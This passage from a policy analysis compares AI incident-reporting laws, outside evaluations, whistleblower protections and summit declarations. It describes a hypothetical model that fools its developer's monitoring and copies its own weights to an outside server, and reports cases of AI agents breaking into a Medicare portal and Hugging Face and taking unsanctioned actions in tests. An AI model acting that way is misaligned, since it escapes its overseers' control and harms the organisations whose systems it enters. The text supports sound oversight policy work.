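The New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly adopted the same definition. Gluck writes that a loss of control is also reportable if it results in "loss of property", but the enacted texts mention only death and bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and deleted a company's records, the loss of those records would not make the incident reportable as a loss of control.

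Presumably a catastrophic risk has materialised only once harm reaches the laws' threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Deception is then the only trigger that clearly applies before anyone gets hurt. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under these laws until it led to death or injury. The developer might never learn that the theft had caused harm, because the thief would run the model on its own computers.

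The EU's definition of a "serious incident" has a much lower bar for harm. It covers events that directly or indirectly lead to one person's death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. But *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that this definition, too, requires actual harm and so leaves out near misses.

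The European Commission's Code of Practice is broader in one respect, because it sets a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights by a thief or by the model itself. The AI Act's definition does not list such breaches, so a developer could argue that a breach becomes reportable only once it leads to one of the listed harms. But the separate deadline would then have little purpose.

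Official guidance has not settled this question. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* notes that the Commission's draft covers the reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the separate duty on model developers.

### When each clock starts

| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) | EU Code |
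|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Clock starts when the developer | discovers the incident | determines that it occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | has facts that support a reasonable belief | becomes aware of its model's involvement |
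| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| First yearly summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 | No equivalent in the Code |

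The 24-hour reports go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, so a developer may have to file twice. The EU's deadlines in days come from the Code. The AI Act itself requires reports "without undue delay", which is the standard for companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta.

Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer, sells a model in the EU and the US. The model tricks the company's monitoring software and copies its own weights to an outside server. An engineer finds logs that strongly suggest this at 9 a.m. on Monday 7 June 2027, and her team confirms it at 9 a.m. on Thursday 10 June.

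If the incident demonstrates enough catastrophic risk to be reportable under state law, the Illinois report is due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because Monday's logs supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The EU report is due on Saturday 12 June. California's is due on 22 June if Tarnfield "discovered" the incident on Monday, or on 25 June if discovery requires confirmation.

New York's deadline is harder to work out because, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours run from either a determination or a reasonable belief, and the text doesn't specify which governs. A reasonable belief normally comes first, so Thursday is the sensible reading, but Tarnfield's lawyers might argue for Sunday.

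If a hacker had stolen the weights instead, only the EU deadline would apply until the theft injured somebody.

The states require developers to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer may file an amended report if it learns more, but it doesn't have to.

Code signatories have to investigate further and describe the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the nonprofit's assessment of AI companies. They must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also keep the records for at least five years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the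 Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission issued a standard form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

All three state laws let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting scheme in place of reports to the state, though no such scheme exists yet. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California's law has no such condition, so its emergency office could stop receiving reports if it approved a federal scheme.

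### What the public learns

The public will learn little about individual incidents from these reports. All three states exempt the reports from public records requests. Each state's governor and legislators receive a yearly summary, which may contain only anonymised and aggregated information about incidents. The Illinois statute only requires the agency to send the summary to those officials, although Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it public.

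Keeping companies anonymous will be difficult with so few developers. If five companies file two reports between them in a year, almost any useful detail could reveal which company filed. Officials will probably have to choose between publishing a summary with very little detail and publishing one that lets readers easily identify the company.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) therefore rates national arrangements separately on whether a reporting duty exists and whether officials have published records of specific incidents. A government can meet the first criterion but not the second.

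In all three states, the public can also report incidents. Officials must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public. If a developer's model breaks into an organisation's systems, none of the three reporting rules requires the developer to warn that organisation, although data-breach laws might.

### Two break-ins in 2026

Two break-ins by OpenAI's models in 2026 show how much the definitions matter. In June, one of the models gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's universal healthcare system. The Australian government commissioned a review in September after OpenAI reported the access, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

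Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. Neither event appears to have injured anyone or caused damage anywhere near $1 billion, which rules out every trigger except deception. That trigger requires a model to have deceived OpenAI itself to get around the company's controls or monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, so breaking into somebody else's computers isn't enough.

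The evaluation exception probably would not help OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because it covers tests designed to get a model to deceive its developer, and this one tested hacking skill. The incident could be reportable if the agents deceived OpenAI to get out of the test environment, but probably not if they found a way out that nobody had blocked.

The same uncertainty applies to the Medicare portal. The model's access was unauthorised, but that alone does not establish that it deceived OpenAI. But if OpenAI had lost control of the model, and the model had then corrupted a patient's records and caused a treatment that injured them, California would have required a report within 15 days, even though the model's behaviour could have been the same in both cases.

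The EU's AI Act probably doesn't cover models still used only for research. If the agents ran on a released model, the evaluation setting would not exempt them, and the Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches would be the most likely to apply. That deadline would fit the Medicare incident better than the rule on fundamental rights, because EU law may not protect Australian patients' data. Both events took place before August 2026, when the AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules.

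If both incidents were reportable, OpenAI's deadlines would have depended on when it discovered them or had good reason to suspect them, not on when the break-in happened. A developer with poor monitoring can therefore report months after an event and still be on time, so the duty to monitor is as important as the deadline. The Code sets requirements for monitoring, while the states leave it largely to each company's framework.

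Australia had no AI-specific reporting duty when the Medicare incident happened. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that, as of May 2026, only the EU and California had one in operation. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied, reporting duties mostly ran through channels built for other purposes. The Australian review recommended that the government consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behavior or cyber incidents". The government has accepted this recommendation and plans a law that includes rapid notification. A duty in those words would cover both break-ins, and no one would have to show injury or deception.

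### Near misses, linked events and irreversible harm

In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) examined when an AI incident should lead to an international response. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI rules and from fields such as aviation, finance and public health, and reduced them to eight criteria. They tested these on ten documented cases and on variations of each. Five of the ten cases qualified for international escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three required no action.

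The gaps the researchers found in California's and the EU's rules matter for international escalation as well as national reporting. Although the two have different purposes, an incident that no developer has to report at home is unlikely to reach other governments in time. Ten cases can't cover every type of risk, however, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified some of the cases differently.

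The most serious gap concerns near misses, events that could easily have caused severe harm but did not. One of the ten cases was an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which are digital keys to other services. An attacker could have done the same. Aviation, industrial safety and banking have arrangements for learning from near misses, but Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires developers to report them.

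Reporting duties generally apply only after harm occurs. For example, California would not require a report if a model gave a user expert help with a biological weapon but police stopped the attack. California's rule on deception and the Code's five-day deadline, on its broader reading, are narrow exceptions that can apply before any harm occurs.

Gomez and colleagues propose that three kinds of event be escalated immediately, even if no harm has occurred yet: expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a dangerous model's weights, and an AI system's escape from its developer's control. The Hugging Face break-in would probably qualify if the agents had escaped OpenAI's control.

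Another gap is that the rules apply to each incident separately. The clearest example is Grok, xAI's chatbot. Thousands of unconnected users exploited its image feature to make sexualised pictures of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. No single picture comes close to being a catastrophe, and California has no rule for counting them together. The Code allows a company to combine similar serious incidents in one report, but each must be serious on its own.

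Gomez and colleagues propose counting smaller incidents together if they share a cause and occur within a set period. This would work best when one company can see them all. If the same trick defeated the safeguards of five companies' models, each company might notice only a few failures, and none would see the pattern. One of their cases is a Russian influence campaign that used generative AI. Intelligence agencies, journalists and media auditors found the campaign, but no developer's systems gave any sign of it, so even perfect reporting by developers would have missed it.

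The remaining gap is that the rules have no way to escalate an incident on the grounds that its harm would be permanent. Waiting for proof of injury makes least sense in a case like the theft of a model, because the developer cannot recover every copy. A hospital, by comparison, can often restore its computers after an attack.

The EU definition uses irreversibility only to narrow the reporting duty. Disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a week-long power cut might not count under that heading if engineers restored the supply. It could still count if it seriously harmed people's health or property. Gomez and colleagues would instead treat lasting harm that crosses borders as a reason to escalate an incident that otherwise seemed too minor.

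### How much should companies report?

The main argument for wider reporting is that developers usually see the danger first. A company may notice that someone has copied its weights but have no way to learn what the thief does with them. The authorities might later see the damage without knowing about the theft. Gomez and colleagues call this "detection asymmetry" and point out that developers also have the least incentive to report. A rule that requires proof of harm therefore depends on evidence the company often can't obtain.

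The strongest argument against a duty to report every unsanctioned action immediately is that the volume of reports could easily bury the few that matter. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed nineteen cases of agents taking unsanctioned action across ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Those runs may not be typical, but at that rate a company that carried out 200 similar runs in a year would have about 380 events to report, more than the 362 incidents that the AI Incident Database, a public archive, recorded worldwide in 2025.

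This is a good reason to sort near misses by severity, but not to ignore them all. Developers could report theft of model weights, serious break-ins and escapes from control within days, and send totals for lesser events every few months. California could collect those totals along with the internal-use summaries that large developers already send its emergency office. Officials would need staff who can tell whether a rising total means that models are becoming more dangerous or that companies are looking harder for incidents.

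Short deadlines also produce mistaken reports. After 72 hours, a company may still not know whether its model, a customer or an outside hacker caused a breach. The EU approach handles this fairly well, because the first report can be provisional and later ones must correct it. In the states, corrections are optional, so a wrong first report could stay on file. Compulsory updates would fix this without delaying urgent reports, as a longer deadline would.

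Companies may also fear that an early report will become evidence against them, particularly now that California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* reports the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but cautions that this has yet to be tested in practice. Under aviation's no-blame principle, investigators try to prevent the next accident rather than assign fault. AI regulators could adopt a version of this for prompt reports of near misses while keeping penalties for companies that conceal them. Full immunity would go too far because it would let a company escape the consequences of careless testing by reporting it quickly.

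Security is a narrower objection. A report might describe an unfixed weakness, and a government office that collected many such reports would attract hackers. The state laws reduce this danger by keeping reports out of public records and directing officials to weigh security before sharing them, although New York leaves this to its office's discretion. The first report also needs little technical detail. Officials can start to respond if they know which system the model entered, what it could reach there and whether the way in is still open. The developer can give the exact method directly to the organisation that has to fix the weakness.

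## Who checks what developers say?

Developers write nearly everything that the frontier laws require them to publish or report, and few rules require outside checks. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must bring in external evaluators, with two exceptions. California and New York require large developers only to disclose how much they used outsiders.

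Third-party evaluators test the model, while compliance auditors inspect the company's records to see whether it followed its safety framework and the law. Employees may be able to warn of problems that neither the tests nor the records would reveal.

Suppose again that Tarnfield, the invented developer, left the two biology trials with the worst results out of its model report by calling them pilot studies. An outside team that repeated the trial might get a similarly bad result, and so find the danger without knowing about the pilots. An auditor who read Tarnfield's records could find the pilots, but wouldn't learn whether the trial was a good test. If a manager had deleted the records, perhaps only the staff who ran the pilots could disclose them.

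### External evaluators under the EU Code

Under the AI Act, providers can do the required model evaluations themselves. The Code goes further than the Act, as companies complained during its drafting. According to METR's comparison of the laws, a signatory should engage independent evaluators for each new frontier model, and at least every six months after that for its most capable ones. Where security allows, the evaluators may get the model's written reasoning and the internal signals it produces while running.

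A signatory can skip the outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. This makes sense for a small update, because evaluators are scarce and would mostly repeat old work. But the signatory makes the comparison itself, largely from its own evidence. If its tests miss a dangerous new ability, it will conclude that the two models are alike, and no outside evaluator will correct the mistake.

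According to CSIS, the other exception applies when a company cannot find adequate experts. A company could offer terms that no serious evaluator would accept and then say it had found nobody. The AI Office would have to judge whether the company had really tried.

### How Illinois got its audit

American legislators have repeatedly added audit requirements to AI bills and then removed them. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required yearly audits and placed obligations on the auditors. SB 53 gained an audit requirement in July 2025 but lost it before the final vote, and New York's RAISE Act lost its original audit requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. A Massachusetts bill now copies the disclosure rule that California and New York adopted, while a Michigan bill would still require audits but is not close to passing.

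Illinois kept its audit, and the Daily Herald reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. Their support is a little surprising, since CSIS blames industry opposition for the removal of audits elsewhere. It is likely due in part to the Illinois duty being milder than it sounds. CSIS discusses it under third-party model evaluation, but the Illinois General Assembly's text requires an audit of compliance and does not require the auditor to test a model. METR calls the audit "procedural" for this reason.

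The auditor must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the findings. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, describe the audit's methods, disclose conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. The developer can protect its secrets by making auditors read documents on its premises and forbidding them to take copies or notes.

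The Act requires experience of "employing or contracting with" people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, so an accounting or consulting firm could probably qualify by hiring a few specialists.

An audit of this kind would be useful against Tarnfield, which made a precise promise. It would do little about the rival whose framework only requires the chief executive to consider the test results. If he had considered them, the auditor would have to report that the company complied, however dangerous the model was. The audit also covers only the section of the Act on frameworks, model reports and related statements. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor would look at how a company handled incidents mainly where its framework made promises about them.

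Illinois will accept compliance with federal rules in place of its own only if those rules require independent audits that are at least roughly as strict. This partly protects its audit requirement from a weaker federal law, though Congress could still override the state law altogether.

### Testing by governments

Government bodies also test models, mostly with the companies' consent. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CSIS. The executive order of June 2026 did not make this access compulsory. The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on companies' consent, because the UK has no frontier-model law requiring developers to give it access. The EU's AI Office, however, has a legal power to evaluate models itself.

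Government testers may know things about weapons or hostile states that no nonprofit can learn. But a company can withdraw from a voluntary agreement, and tests of a model would not show whether the company had followed its own framework.

US companies may be less free to refuse government testing than the word "voluntary" implies. On 12 June 2026 the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. A company that could face such an order has good reason to cooperate with the government's testers, even though no statute requires it to.

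### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these teams to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September.

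Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic began with METR and also works with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

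OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms vary, and two of the four have published theirs in some detail, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
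| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Company's control over publication | Can require redactions, but has no veto | Can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
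| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether redactions affected important findings | How redactions and refusals limit its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |

The restriction on internal-only models matters a lot because the public knows least about them. Transluce will study at least one and can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the public will see only its findings about released models. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI also approves the individual staff members Transluce sends.

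Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that her team had ignored an alarm from the monitoring software. If OpenAI declined to confirm this and Apollo found no record of it, Apollo could disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

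In one of the other two assessments, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can choose its own priorities within that run. In the other, Goodfire, which studies models' inner workings, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work, which seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some findings.

He welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge, even if it plausibly satisfies the companies' accord with the White House. Many safety researchers agree, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In early December, Apollo complained that OpenAI was restricting it to "one part of one model's training", which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent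 Safety Audit* (2026). Apollo may now be unable to determine whether the models can work against users, or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right about what the two sides agreed. They know about the dispute partly because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

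### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's work shows what a well-informed outsider can add. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report which argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's documents would have had to work out both objections without the private evidence.

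On the same day, METR published a broader study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

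This is a fair reason for secrecy, since publishing a way to speed up AI research could be dangerous. But readers have to trust METR instead of checking its reasoning, and much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. An official with a legal right to see the unredacted version could reduce this problem without revealing anything to competitors.

### Employees who warn the authorities

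California gives its broadest protection to the small group of employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to act, and the company may not retaliate. The company must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports.

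California protects all other employees who report what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law. This protection now covers more reports, because a large developer that breaks its own published framework also breaks SB 53.

A vague framework makes whistleblowing riskier, as well as making the company harder to fine. An engineer who works on making models faster and has no safety duties might learn that his company is about to release a model after an alarming biology result. If he works at Tarnfield, whose framework forbids the release, he can report a breach of the law. If he works at the rival with the vague framework, he may have nothing unlawful to report, and the protection for warnings about lawful dangers does not cover him.

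Illinois has similar rules for risk staff and lets them report through a state hotline too. It also amended its general whistleblower law to protect anyone who in good faith discloses a violation of the Act. The amendment does not specify who may receive the disclosure, so METR thinks it might protect an employee who goes to the press.

Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act protects whistleblowers. METR's summary table implies that it does, since it lists the Act's duties as the same as California's apart from frameworks and reporting times. CSIS, which followed the bill through its drafts, reports that legislators removed the protection, and calls this a missed opportunity. CSIS's account is more specific. New York's general labour law reduces the loss, because it already protects workers who report lawbreaking or a substantial danger to public safety. But that law was not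 written for AI companies and, unlike California's, does not require them to tell risk staff about their rights.

The EU protects whistleblowers mainly through the Whistleblowing Directive, a general law that covers employees whose contracts are under EU law. CSIS considers it quite strict. The AI Office has an online tool for receiving reports. The Code also commits companies to telling workers about their whistleblower policy every year, and mentions not retaliating against workers as an example of a healthy risk culture. The Directive probably doesn't protect an engineer in San Francisco who works on a model sold in Europe, so she would have to rely on California law.

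Embedded evaluators may see as much as the company's own risk staff, but Illinois law covers only employees, and METR's staff do not work for Anthropic. If they found something alarming, they could probably publish only what their agreement allowed.

### Should outside checks be compulsory?

The best argument for making outside checks compulsory is that a company with something to hide can refuse a voluntary check, or narrow it once it has started. An evaluator that needs the company's goodwill to return the next year has little power to resist. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke all of METR's authority at any time. A legal right of access would remove that weakness, but only if a regulator enforced it.

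Some objections are practical. There are few qualified evaluators, and Gyges thinks METR's staff is too small for the job. METR is already assessing Anthropic and OpenAI, working with the UK institute, and giving the EU's AI Office technical help.

A rough calculation suggests that ordinary model testing would not need a huge workforce. If five developers each released four major models a year, and every model needed a separate team for each of the Code's four risks for 20 working days, the total would be:

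5 × 4 × 4 × 20 = 1,600 team-days

That is about seven teams working full time. Embedding evaluators takes far more labour, since Apollo is using six people for four months on one set of questions at one company. Funding is growing, and METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. A deadline also gives firms a reason to train people. They have about a year and a half to build expertise before the Illinois audits begin, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

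More evaluators would also mean more places from which someone could steal secrets. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. These incidents make Illinois's rules on reading documents at the company's premises look more reasonable, even if the rules slow auditors down.

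Independence is harder to secure. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace, and developers have given METR free access and computing credits. Social ties can also compromise independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's published disagreements with Anthropic are good evidence that it can resist this pressure, at least while the stakes are moderate, but weaker evidence that it would do so if a bad finding could delay a release worth billions of dollars.

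Illinois deals with part of this problem by banning financial interests and pay that depends on the audit's result. However, the developer still picks the auditor and can switch firms the next year, so a firm that wants to keep the work has a reason to be lenient. The state could remove that incentive by assigning auditors itself and billing developers for the audits.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, raises the more basic worry that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. METR itself said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything.

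Her point is a strong objection to a law that would require an auditor to certify a model as safe, but a much weaker one to the Illinois audit. Checking whether Tarnfield ran the trial it promised, recorded every result and withheld the model as its framework required takes access and patience, but no new science. The auditors will still need to agree on what "substantially complied" means, because the Act refers to generally accepted standards and frontier safety has none yet. Otherwise, two auditors could look at the same pilot studies and disagree about whether leaving them out was a material deviation.

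Trade groups that criticised the Illinois bill also raised concerns about liability, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. If an evaluator finds no serious problem in a model and someone then uses it in an attack that causes $1 billion in damage, the victims may sue the evaluator along with the developer. According to MultiState, only the attorney general can enforce the three state laws, so the victims could not sue under them, but they might still sue the evaluator for negligence. A large accounting firm can insure itself against such a claim, while a nonprofit with a few dozen staff might decline the work.

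Lawmakers could limit liability for evaluators who follow a published method and disclose what they could not examine, while keeping reckless or dishonest evaluators fully liable. Complete immunity would be a mistake, because an evaluator that risked nothing by approving a dangerous model would have even less reason to disagree with the company that hired it.

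## What do summit declarations commit governments to?

Governments have discussed many of the same duties, including independent testing, at international summits and meetings, and have issued five main declarations since November 2023. These commit governments mainly to cooperate, support research and develop policies of their own choosing. None includes a penalty or makes anyone responsible for checking whether governments keep their commitments.

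Diplomats choose the verbs in summit declarations carefully. Governments that "note" a safety measure acknowledge that it exists, those that "encourage" it want others to adopt it, and those that "commit" to it make a promise, but no court would enforce it.

### What the governments signed

At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the EU agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The US and China are among them, but Russia is not. The governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, and affirmed that developers of unusually powerful AI have a "particularly strong responsibility" for ensuring its safety, including by testing it.

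The governments were more cautious about transparency. They encouraged "all relevant actors to provide context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about their plans for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The governments themselves agreed to work on "respective risk-based policies" and recognised that these might differ from country to country. A government could plausibly claim to have done this by merely publishing advice for companies.

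A smaller group also discussed testing in a session on the summit's second day. The chair's statement from that session, *Safety Testing* (2023), lists ten countries, the EU and ten companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It does not list China. The same ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration six months later.

*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains little about developers. The leaders recognised the "particular responsibility" of organisations that develop and deploy frontier AI, and noted the safety commitments that companies made at the same summit. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a longer statement. China signed neither text, and Brazil and Ireland, which had joined the Bletchley Declaration, are not among the 27 countries.

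The ministers were much more specific about what could go wrong. They described models that could help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They also recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models in their own countries. That comes close to a promise to regulate, but a framework need not be a law. The passage also covers only models that are "commercially or publicly available", which leaves out models that a company uses only in-house.

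The ministers planned to identify thresholds at which risks would be severe if nobody took precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no thresholds and does not mention frontier models (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories "note the voluntary commitments" from the earlier summits and promise to "continue the work on AI transparency", without explaining what that work is. China signed, along with 57 other countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. ThePrint reported that the US and the UK refused. The statement contained no safety duties for developers, so their refusal is weak evidence that they opposed such duties.

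Both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration a year later. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including China and Russia, as endorsers, along with the EU and a UN agency for rural development. On safety, the governments "recognize the importance of security in AI systems, industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and suitable policies. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration, mostly to describe new platforms and guidelines. The declaration places no expectations on developers.

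The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Emmanuel Macron presented on 9 November 2026, is different because companies signed it too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the following day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the UK but omits the Japanese firm Sakana AI, leaving nine companies. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussion, but the US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

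Developers that signed the Paris Call "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks". They also commit to having a way to shut down models, including during training and internal use. The shutdown commitment covers only operations within the developer's control, so it avoids the objection about downloaded copies that critics raised against California's abandoned shutdown requirement.

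The governments committed themselves to less. They promised whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, but they only "recognize the value" of better arrangements for sharing warnings about incidents. The passage on warnings includes "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover many of the near misses that current laws don't require developers to report.

Only Canada, France, Japan and the Netherlands have signed a text on all five occasions, if the ministers' statement counts for Seoul.

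### Five tests

A promise is easier to enforce, or even to criticise, if it is clear who must act, what they must do and by when, who checks that they have done it, and what happens if they haven't. The table shows how clear the most relevant promise or statement in each text is on these points.

| Text | Who must act? | What must they do? | By when? | Who verifies? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
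| Bletchley, November 2023 | "All relevant actors" | Be open about their safety plans (encouraged) | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Governments, with companies and researchers | Identify thresholds for severe risk (planned) | Before the Paris summit, as an "ambition" | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments | Continue work on AI transparency | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
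| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nobody in particular | Nothing specific; governments recognise voluntary measures | No date | Nobody | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026: developers | Companies that signed | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks; be able to shut models down | No date | Independent evaluators, "where appropriate" | Nothing |
| Paris Call, November 2026: governments | Governments that signed | Offer whistleblowers secure channels | No date | Nobody | Nothing |

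The only date in the table passed without a visible result, since the Paris statement did not mention the thresholds. This did not technically break a promise, because the ministers had only planned to work on proposals. Stanciuc notes that two and a half years after Seoul, the Paris Call also has no shared risk limits.

The Paris Call is strongest on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists "verification" among the areas where results are urgent, as does the Dutch government's version. The Canadian version omits the word, which suggests that the signatories did not settle the wording at once. Developers agreed to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements.

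Suppose Tarnfield, the invented developer, had signed the Paris Call and then left the two worst biology trials out of its model report. It would have broken its promise to disclose known risks. An outside evaluator might have found the omission, but Tarnfield could have decided that outside evaluation was not appropriate for this model. Even if the omission became public, the text gives the other signatories no way to respond, not even a procedure for removing Tarnfield from the list.

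One sentence in the Paris Call looks much stronger. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. This has some force in France, where the EU's AI Act already applies. The UK has no frontier-model law, so developers there have little to comply with so far. It is also unclear who "we" refers to, which matters because a government can ensure that others comply with a standard, while a company can mostly ensure only its own compliance.

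### Rewriting a sentence as a duty

The Bletchley sentence on transparency would need several additions before anyone could enforce it. An enforceable version might read:

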